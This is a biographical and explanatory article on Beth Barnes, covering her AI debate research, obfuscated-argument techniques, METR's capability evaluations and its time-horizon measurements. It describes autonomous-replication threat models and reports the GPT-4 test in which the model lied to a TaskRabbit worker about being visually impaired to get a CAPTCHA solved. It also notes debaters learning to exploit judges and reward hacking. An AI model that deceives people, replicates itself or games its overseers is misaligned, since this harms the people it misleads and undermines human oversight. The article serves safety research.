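# Beth Barnes: from debate research at OpenAI to founding METR

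## Career and recognition: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and METR

Beth Barnes is an AI safety researcher and the founder and chief executive of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR tests what the most advanced AI systems can do and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. Barnes worked for two of those developers, DeepMind and OpenAI, before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, in 2022. There she built the evaluation team that became METR at the end of 2023.

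Barnes's work is based on the views that people can oversee AI systems more expert than themselves, that tests can find dangerous capabilities before they do harm, and that someone outside the AI companies must do the testing. She worked on oversight at OpenAI, then made capability testing her main job after leaving.

### Alignment, oversight and evaluation

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check its work, which is the hard part. Developers train current models partly by having people rate the models' answers and rewarding the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once a system has more knowledge than its raters, a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one, so training can teach the system to produce answers that look right, whether or not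 they are.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. In April 2021 Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, interviewed Barnes about the idea. She described the goal, which she credited to her former OpenAI colleague Paul Christiano, as an overseer who can learn everything the model knows. People could then catch a deceptive model by asking whether it was deceiving them, and could themselves use any knowledge the model might otherwise use against them. Barnes was fairly confident that such an overseer would be enough and less sure that it was necessary. It would not prevent failures caused by a model's ignorance, such as a robot walking off a cliff because it doesn't know what a cliff is.

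Christiano's own proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, illustrates how such a method might work. Suppose someone choosing where to go on holiday could give smaller questions to copies of themselves. One copy looks up flight prices, another the climate, and a third travel restrictions, and each may pass still smaller questions to further copies. Nobody can copy a person, so developers train a model to imitate the person on the small questions. The person then works on a larger question with that model's help, and the developers train a second model to imitate the two working together. Repeated often enough, this process should produce a model that does the work of the whole tree of copies, although no human ever had to judge more than a small piece. At OpenAI, Barnes researched a closely related method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a less expert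 human judges which is right.

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, designed backwards from a specific way it might cause harm. In Filan's second interview with her, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (July 2024), Barnes laid out the steps. The evaluator begins with a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen, and asks what the AI would have to do for it to come true. The evaluator then turns those activities into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly, and tries to find shorter and cheaper tasks that still track the original danger.

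In autonomous replication, an AI system keeps itself running on a server, obtains money and computing power, and makes more copies of itself. To do this, it might have to find a criminal group willing to rent it servers while a government tries to prevent the deal. Testers cannot let a model do that for real, so they have to build a legal stand-in, which will differ from the real activity in ways that may make it easier or harder. Barnes treats each such step as one that can fail, and wants evaluators to understand how it could.

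Ordinary AI benchmarks are usually fixed sets of questions, often aimed at a general ability rather than a particular harm. Barnes wants an evaluation to also include the testing procedure, in which the tester first fixes accidental failures on a set of practice tasks, then runs the model on tasks held back for the test. She also warned against interpreting a model's scores like a person's. A medical exam reveals a fair amount about how good a doctor a person will be, but much less about a model, because models have different strengths and weaknesses from people.

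In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a 2023 talk to an effective altruism conference, Barnes explained why it made sense to measure capabilities even if alignment is the underlying problem. She said the models of the day were safe because they were unable to do dangerous tasks, not because they were aligned. When her team tried to get a model to carry out such tasks, it tried and failed rather than refusing. The safety case therefore rested entirely on inability, so that was what evaluators needed to check. She expected the harder questions about a model's intentions to arise once models became competent enough.

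### Cambridge, DeepMind and OpenAI

Barnes studied computer science at the University of Cambridge, according to *Beth Barnes*, a short profile from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The profile adds that as a student she founded Future of Sentience (FuSe), a society concerned with improving the long-run future. Before she turned to AI, she planned to study biology. TEDxExeter's *Beth Barnes* (2015) introduces her as a speaker on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. She was then in her last year at Exeter College and hoped to read biological natural sciences at Cambridge. She was considering research into biosecurity, work against neglected tropical diseases, or biological software engineering. The Exeter College she attended is in the city of Exeter, but Oxford has a college of the same name, which may be why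 accounts of her education sometimes mention Oxford.

At DeepMind, Barnes was research assistant to Shane Legg, the company's chief scientist. According to *Beth Barnes*, her official METR biography, she worked on scaling laws for forecasting progress in deep learning. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. With a reliable law, a forecaster can estimate how well a larger model will perform before it is trained. METR's best-known result, a chart of how long a task AI systems can complete, is also an attempt to find a trend steady enough to extrapolate.

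By the time of her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes was a researcher at OpenAI and had already stopped working on debate. In her debate work, she had used people as stand-ins for the AI debaters. People who knew physics argued over physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. Barnes thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this, since much of it consisted of watching people exploit the rules and then changing the rules.

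According to METR, Barnes also helped OpenAI develop safety targets and evaluated code models, which write computer programs, for misalignment before their release. A code model is misaligned in this sense if it pursues something other than what its user intends, which is different from programming badly. The evaluations were the closest of her work at the two companies to her later job, because they involved examining a finished model for a specific problem before the public could use it, although she was employed by the model's developer at the time.

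Barnes was also among the several dozen people who wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI*, a report led by Miles Brundage that CSER lists beside her profile. The report covers ways for outsiders to check what AI developers say about their systems, which is close to the problem METR later took on.

### From ARC Evals to METR

By April 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI and was setting up a research organisation, ARC. Barnes joined it in 2022, partly, she later explained, to be an independent voice. In an early hiring notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, she described the evaluations project as new and sought one generalist technical researcher and one engineer focused on web development.

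The project was named ARC Evals. According to its first website, Barnes ran it with advice from Christiano, then ARC's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky. It had a small staff of employees and contractors and operated largely separately from ARC's other work. Barnes said in the 2023 talk that it would be good if somebody had the job of looking at models and deciding whether they were lethal, and that her team was trying to take on that job.

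ARC Evals started with evaluations of autonomous replication, in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Research* dates the team's public update on its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to 17 March 2023. The team called this early work experimental and wrote that it had not yet completed an evaluation of any model that it would consider authoritative. It was also considering safety standards that companies might adopt voluntarily, perhaps with certificates for those that met them, but had not decided whether to go ahead.

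Emma Abele began working with Barnes in the same month and, according to METR's *Emma Abele*, helped turn the evaluation project into an independent nonprofit. In 2023, after submitting comments to a US government inquiry on AI accountability, ARC Evals announced that it planned to spin out of ARC "in the coming months". In an update that December, it announced that it was now called METR and that its incubation at ARC was over. Barnes was advertising jobs under the METR name by 26 December.

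Barnes left OpenAI for ARC, although TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2024) and *Beth Barnes* (2026) both say she left in 2022 to found METR. Her team was an ARC project for nearly all of 2023, which METR counts as its first full year of operation. *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with Barnes in the magazine *Asterisk*, introduces her as the leader of a team at ARC. The team examined GPT-4 while it was part of ARC, whose head, like Barnes, had recently worked at OpenAI, and this has some bearing on how independent the early tests were.

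| Period | Position or event |
|---|---|
| Before OpenAI | Research assistant to Shane Legg at DeepMind |
| By April 2021 | Researcher at OpenAI, no longer working on debate |
| 2022 | Leaves OpenAI for ARC and starts the evaluations project |
| March 2023 | ARC publishes an update on its GPT-4 and Claude evaluations |
| Later in 2023 | ARC Evals announces its plan to leave ARC |
| December 2023 | ARC Evals becomes METR, a separate nonprofit |
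| By July 2024 | Head of research at METR |
| 2026 | Founder and chief executive of METR |

Barnes has run METR under different titles. After the split, Abele moved from president to executive director and Barnes became head of research, the post she held when Filan interviewed her in July 2024. Abele has been on leave since February 2025 but remains an adviser and board member. Barnes was chief executive by the time she gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. Accounts differ on whether she is METR's founder or a co-founder. METR calls her its "founder" but also credits Abele with helping to form the organisation.

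METR has grown from a small team and now lists 27 technical staff and six people in operations, apart from its leadership and policy staff. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For most of its history, the group measured the abilities of AI agents, which are systems that act on a computer with little supervision. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them if they did. Barnes had expected this shift in 2023, when the main reason to think models were safe was still that they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. As AI systems have improved, METR has also revised a list on its website of things they would probably do at some point. ARC Evals had included finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes, but METR has since removed that item, with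 a footnote explaining that AI systems can now do it.

### Recognition and outside roles

In 2023 Vox gave Barnes and Christiano a joint entry, about ARC's evaluations, on its Future Perfect 50, an annual list of people working to improve the future. In September 2024 TIME included Barnes on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. TIME highlighted the test in which GPT-4 misled a hired worker about being a machine, attributing it to METR although the team was then still part of ARC. It also credited Barnes with helping Anthropic develop its responsible scaling policy, a published commitment to take set precautions, or stop scaling, if its models reach set capability levels.

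TIME listed Barnes again in August 2026, this time focusing on METR's body of measurements rather than a single memorable test. It led with METR's chart of time horizons, the length of task that an AI system can complete, which executives and investors cite as readily as people who fear the technology do. It also described a 2025 METR study which found that AI coding assistants had slowed experienced engineers down. Barnes told the magazine that she was proudest of being willing to publish evidence that points in different directions. She argued that the two results conflict less than they seem to, because people can overrate current AI and still underestimate where it is heading. TIME also noted METR's public criticism of companies that give it access to their models. Journalists compile these lists, so they are better evidence that METR's findings are widely known than that its methods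 are sound.

Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, is also connected to LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *Team* page lists her after the board and the advisory council, in a group made up mostly of university professors and researchers from other institutes. The organization publishes a biography of Barnes but gives her no LawZero title, whereas it labels its directors as such. Her place in this group suggests that she is an outside adviser or collaborator.

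## Can a non-expert judge find the truth by hearing two experts argue?

At OpenAI, Barnes studied how a person who knows little about a subject could get correct answers from an expert who might be lying. *Writeup*, an account of the work in late 2019 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives the example of a company that pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The company will get lazy and incorrect answers. AI systems trained on human ratings face the same incentive, so a method that made human experts answer honestly might also work for training AI.

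### One path through a tree of arguments

The team tested a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Developers train the systems by having them play this game against each other many times, and can then ask for an answer without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

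In their example, a judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All the possible points and counterpoints about the choice would form an enormous tree, but the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are skilled and always attack the weakest point they can find, the judge can probably trust an answer that survives on that path.

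This hope depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split a hard question into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano's iterated amplification also depends on it, but is harder to test with humans. Barnes told Filan that an amplification tree with 30 questions needs 30 people, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. She and Christiano mostly did not expect developers to train AI systems by debate. They studied it because a dishonest strategy that works in debate should correspond to a fault in amplification. Irving thought it more likely than they did that developers would use debate.

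Irving and colleagues also had a mathematical reason for optimism. They showed that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below some 90-digit number. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After about 300 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, so the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

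Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. AI debaters revealed a few pixels to a weak image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They had not yet tested whether people could judge arguments in ordinary language.

### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving began those tests in 2019, with people in place of the AI debaters. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could reliably get right. It aimed for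 judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most 10 minutes.

The team originally planned to show transcripts to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: judges' accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading one explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. The workers tended to rush, but carelessness was not the main problem, because debates also failed with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team decided that honesty needed a large, systematic advantage, which a small gain over a baseline would not establish. A high target was also quicker to measure. The researchers switched to debating mostly among themselves, looking for dishonest strategies that worked and changing the rules to stop them.

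At first, dishonest debaters won by ignoring awkward questions, pretending not to understand them, or changing the subject with a question of their own. The team responded with structured recursion. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objects to one, and the next round is only about that objection. The last round should concern something very narrow, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

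The short claims left room for ambiguity. In one debate about floating ice, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus its air bubble in another. A judge who saw only one part could not notice the switch. The team's solution was cross-examination, which relies on developers being able to save a copy of an AI system. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, before it could know which meaning would be convenient later. The copy must either commit to one meaning, which the opponent can then attack, or give inconsistent answers, which the opponent can show to the judge. In the human debates, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could play the saved copy. Barnes told Filan that she was most pleased with this rule, though she gave others most of the credit for it.

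Uncertain claims needed a different fix. Suppose the honest estimate is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 follow-up, describes a rule that removes this advantage by scoring debaters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. The overconfident debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one 98% of the time but about 5.3 points less the other 2%, an average loss of about 0.09. A system trained to get the highest average score should therefore give honest probabilities.

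According to the follow-up, the team also went back to hiring judges, this time with a screening test. Candidates had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the team got careful readers who were not physics experts.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Structured recursion works only if the honest debater knows which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often hide the flawed claim by using an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false answer. Both debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it.

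They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors are extremely hard to find. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, and supports this with a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, plus a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and claims both that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it.

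The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without learning something about the factors. The dishonest debater can split the range in any disputed claim into two smaller ranges, and then split those. Almost any small range the judge inspects will contain no factor, so the claim about it will be true. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof contains an error that is too hard to find, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

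Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could probably see that finding an error in a fairly short proof would be much easier than factoring a huge number. They were more worried about physics, where they believed they could build such arguments for all the questions they had been studying.

The general recipe is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false answer F, a debater picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the "if" statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first statement is false, but the "if" statement counts as true in formal logic. The debater can split every statement again in a similar way, and the set will still contain only one false statement, even after ten rounds have produced 1,024 statements.

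If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, a judge who checks 20 at random will find the flaw only 2% of the time. An honest argument of the same length always passes this check, and the dishonest one passes 98% of the time. A judge who began undecided about whether an argument was honest should therefore be only about 50.5% confident that it is honest after 20 clean checks. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

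A judge who refused to trust any long argument would reject honest ones too, because honest arguments in the physics debates were long and depended on many claims all being true. Two honest argument trees had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. To favour the honest side at the end, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

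This greatly reduced what they thought debate could do in theory. Cross-examination had extended the original result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. For realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur). For these, one party can write out a proof of manageable length and a checker with limited time can verify it, using some randomness. This excludes the arguments they had hoped to trust, which are too big for anyone to write out or read in full. An AI system trained to imitate a human checker could do the checking, so the argument could still be too long for a person to check, but the work would grow with its length.

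Arguments that still hold when some steps are wrong are an exception. If a false conclusion would require at least 100 of the 1,000 steps to be wrong, 20 random checks would catch an error about 88% of the time.

Other researchers still treat the problem as important. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw, and that debate can't train a model to be honest if it often ends in draws. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists ways around the problem as an active area of research.

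### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt at a solution. One debater, Alice, is the prover and breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, is the estimator and says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find a flaw. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. Until the last round, Alice scores by predicting how Bob's new estimates will conflict with his previous ones. In the last round, Bob's estimate is checked against a human judgment.

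Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says his estimate for one is too low, she gains 0.1 points if that subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 points if it is false. The obfuscated argument therefore gains her nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can produce estimates good enough for this using computing power comparable to Alice's.

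However, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one in which small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that the majority do. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to eliminate the majority, so the argument is fairly stable. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps is not stable, because even a 0.1% chance of error at each step can add up to certain failure. Bob can defeat such a proof, even a correct one, by doubting every step slightly. Alice still gains nothing by lying, but the method rejects some true answers. The theorem's original definition of stability contained a mistake, which three additional authors found and fixed in a corrected version dated July 2026.

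Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes commented that she was "really impressed by the technical work", but she did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed. The corrected version of the paper has the same title.

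Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, asked why this hadn't changed Barnes's view more, since the new protocol suggests that obfuscation only keeps some true answers from winning and does not let false ones win. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty is keeping the honest ones. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. The stability condition supports her view, since it works against arguments in which many steps must all be right, as was often true of the honest physics arguments.

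Barnes also gave reasons the problem might be less serious. Her recipe might not work for every false claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. A future protocol might also show whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent method that resembles cross-examination. A checker restores an AI system to an earlier saved state and questions it again, so that its answers can't depend on what else the checker has asked. Unlike debate, this does not require one of two AI systems to be truthful. In one test, the checker consulted an image classifier about 76 times, while running the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million consultations. But the method's guarantee covers only computations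 whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the consulted answers change, so it would not help with a long argument that a single hidden flaw can ruin.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with AI debaters have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain for human judges. Its experiments involved 507 people and questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Weighted votes from groups of judges produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a 6.9% gain in accuracy on claims about COVID-19.

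These gains depend partly on a weak baseline, an adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges. Neither found an overall advantage for other kinds of assistance over consulting a strong model that could give its own answer.

When the judge is a weaker AI model, debate helps only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. The criticism helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This fits Barnes's view that debate works when a debater can point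 to the flaw, although five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Researchers have also started to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to exploit grading errors than standard training with AI feedback does. In another experiment they review, debate improved models' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

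None of these results comes close to showing that ordinary people can judge experts with the 90% reliability that the OpenAI team wanted. In the 2025 comments, Barnes said she still favoured that kind of test, with well-trained judges who engage deeply and a high standard for success. Irving added that experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their successes are weak evidence about whether the problem is real.

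### Why Barnes stopped working on debate

By 2021 Barnes thought debate would need to be combined with something else, partly because experts know many things they can't justify step by step. A physicist may have learned from hundreds of problems that reasoning about energy usually works better than reasoning about forces, but have no other argument to give a judge. Christiano's idea for such cases was imitative generalisation, in which an AI system searches for written guidance that people find plausible and that helps them get known examples right. If the task were to identify dog breeds, people would reject the instruction to label any snowy picture a husky, even if it worked on all the examples so far. Barnes said nobody had a practical version yet, and she was not working on it herself.

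Barnes told Filan in 2021 that she left debate because the team had looked at obfuscated arguments and become "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation" to move on. She called the evidence "really not very solid" and hoped someone would test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She said that even if people proved bad at constructing obfuscated arguments, AI systems trained to debate might become very good at it.

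## Can dangerous capabilities be measured in time?

At ARC, Barnes turned from checking an AI system's answers to identifying its dangerous capabilities before it does any damage. She designs evaluations by working backwards from a possible catastrophe to tasks that a model can attempt.

Barnes would rather begin with a test close to the actual danger, even if it takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Testing directly for whatever mental skill the models still lack would be cheaper, but she told Filan that it is hard to know which skill that is. Researchers have often declared that only a human-level AI could solve some problem, then watched a model solve it in an unexpected way. Test designers also favour questions that are quick to write and mark, and models tend to master these before they can do the real work.

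Her team concentrated on autonomous replication because she was looking for the earliest way a model could do great harm, not necessarily the most likely one. A model would need extraordinary abilities to cause a disaster if its copies couldn't communicate or keep notes, but much less ability if it could acquire servers, coordinate its copies and carry out a plan in stages. Barnes also suspected that the world is safe partly because terrorists and rogue states can't easily recruit large numbers of experts. A model that could run itself might remove that obstacle.

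Replication also limits how much other tests can prove. Suppose evaluators spend weeks trying to get a bioweapon design out of a model and fail. If the model can obtain money and run many copies of itself, it can search for much longer than they did, so their failure is no longer very reassuring.

By 2024 METR was also testing whether models could do AI research, using tasks that would take an engineer at a leading company a day or a few days. Barnes thought it was slightly wrong to call this ability a threat in itself. It mainly affects how early a developer needs to stop, because faster research could carry models past other danger levels very quickly.

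### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals first tried the method on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The team had no access to fine-tuning (training a model further for particular tasks) for GPT-4, so it couldn't check directly whether a failure was fundamental or easy to fix. Instead, the researchers manually corrected the failures they expected developers to fix soon.

GPT-4 was bad at using websites, so a person acted as its browser, describing pages to the model and carrying out its clicks and typing. When it lost track of earlier instructions, the researchers could repeat them. They also corrected its references to text that wasn't there, which Barnes suspected came from training on web pages with missing images.

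Even with this help, GPT-4 seemed very far from being able to replicate on its own. When the team removed one obstacle, the model failed at another. This gave a rough upper limit on what it could do alone, since a model that fails with help should also fail without it. The limit held up fairly well. The team had forecast how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible, and the result was at the low end.

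The most famous test was a minor one in which GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether the client was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment. TIME presented this as proof that the model could deceive people on purpose, but also reported that researchers had given it a hint. Filan remembered the hint as a suggestion that the worker might be a useful resource, and Barnes said it was something like that. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie, but not that it could have planned the scheme alone. Barnes said the team was "just messing around" and was surprised by the attention.

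### Responsible scaling policies

Test results improve safety only if developers act on them. From late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk worked on what companies should promise to do. They first considered asking each company to submit a safety case, an argument that its system is safe enough, for review. They then moved on to a common standard that would require specific precautions after specific test results.

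The standard was hard to write because companies differ so much. Google, for example, already had a team and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, so it could meet some security requirements more easily than OpenAI could. A rule that covered every company either needed many exceptions or was much stricter than necessary. The three decided to let each company set its own red lines, and hoped that outside pressure would make them stricter over time.

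Anthropic, which had been developing similar ideas, published the first responsible scaling policy in 2023. OpenAI and DeepMind then published their own policies, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul more companies promised to write them.

Critics call these policies weak self-regulation, because each company writes its own rules and judges whether it has followed them. Barnes shares some of this concern. "Eventually, we'll need regulation," she told TIME. She liked the clear conditions under which Anthropic's first policy required it to stop scaling, but OpenAI's section on security seemed to her to promise good security without promising to stop if security fell short.

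Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July 2026, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic reaches it if the company observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from extra computing power or other inputs. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might imminently meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already had. She based this conclusion on an assessment of Anthropic by METR, where she works, but took no part in the assessment herself. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Even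 a numerical threshold left room for dispute, which supports the critics' point about who judges whether a threshold has been met.

### How METR measures time horizons

A red line is more useful if developers can see a model approaching it. In 2024 Barnes told Filan that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a good scale. Researchers could forecast how well a larger model would predict text from the web, but could not say how that ability related to danger. She suggested that the time a person needs for a task might measure its difficulty.

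METR introduced such a measure, the 50% time horizon, in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which Barnes co-wrote, defines it as the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

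METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the predicted chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

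The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. They also don't have even odds of success on every task at the horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

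GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months over the whole period, and perhaps every four months in 2024. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the seven-month rate and 64 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work, at the four-month rate. Barnes said in early 2025 that reasonable choices of method gave doubling times from three months to a year, which would put the two-year result between four and 256 hours.

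Models have since improved faster than METR could build tasks to test them. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That month Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by early March. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the collection. In May METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

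The latest update came on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), including Barnes, warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, but the best designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

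### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a 12-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of how long a task the same model could manage in, say, law.

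Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, and a program can check the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result. METR accepts that agents do worse on messy tasks. It also found that they perform substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

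In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low standard. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR replies that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, and that measuring 99% reliability would require many more very short tasks, almost none of them faulty. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but the shorter horizon is more relevant to someone who needs dependable work.

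*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that accounting for uncertainty in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the timings could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be biased if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, but the available data were not enough to settle this.

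Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly any more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore do not always represent equal progress. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

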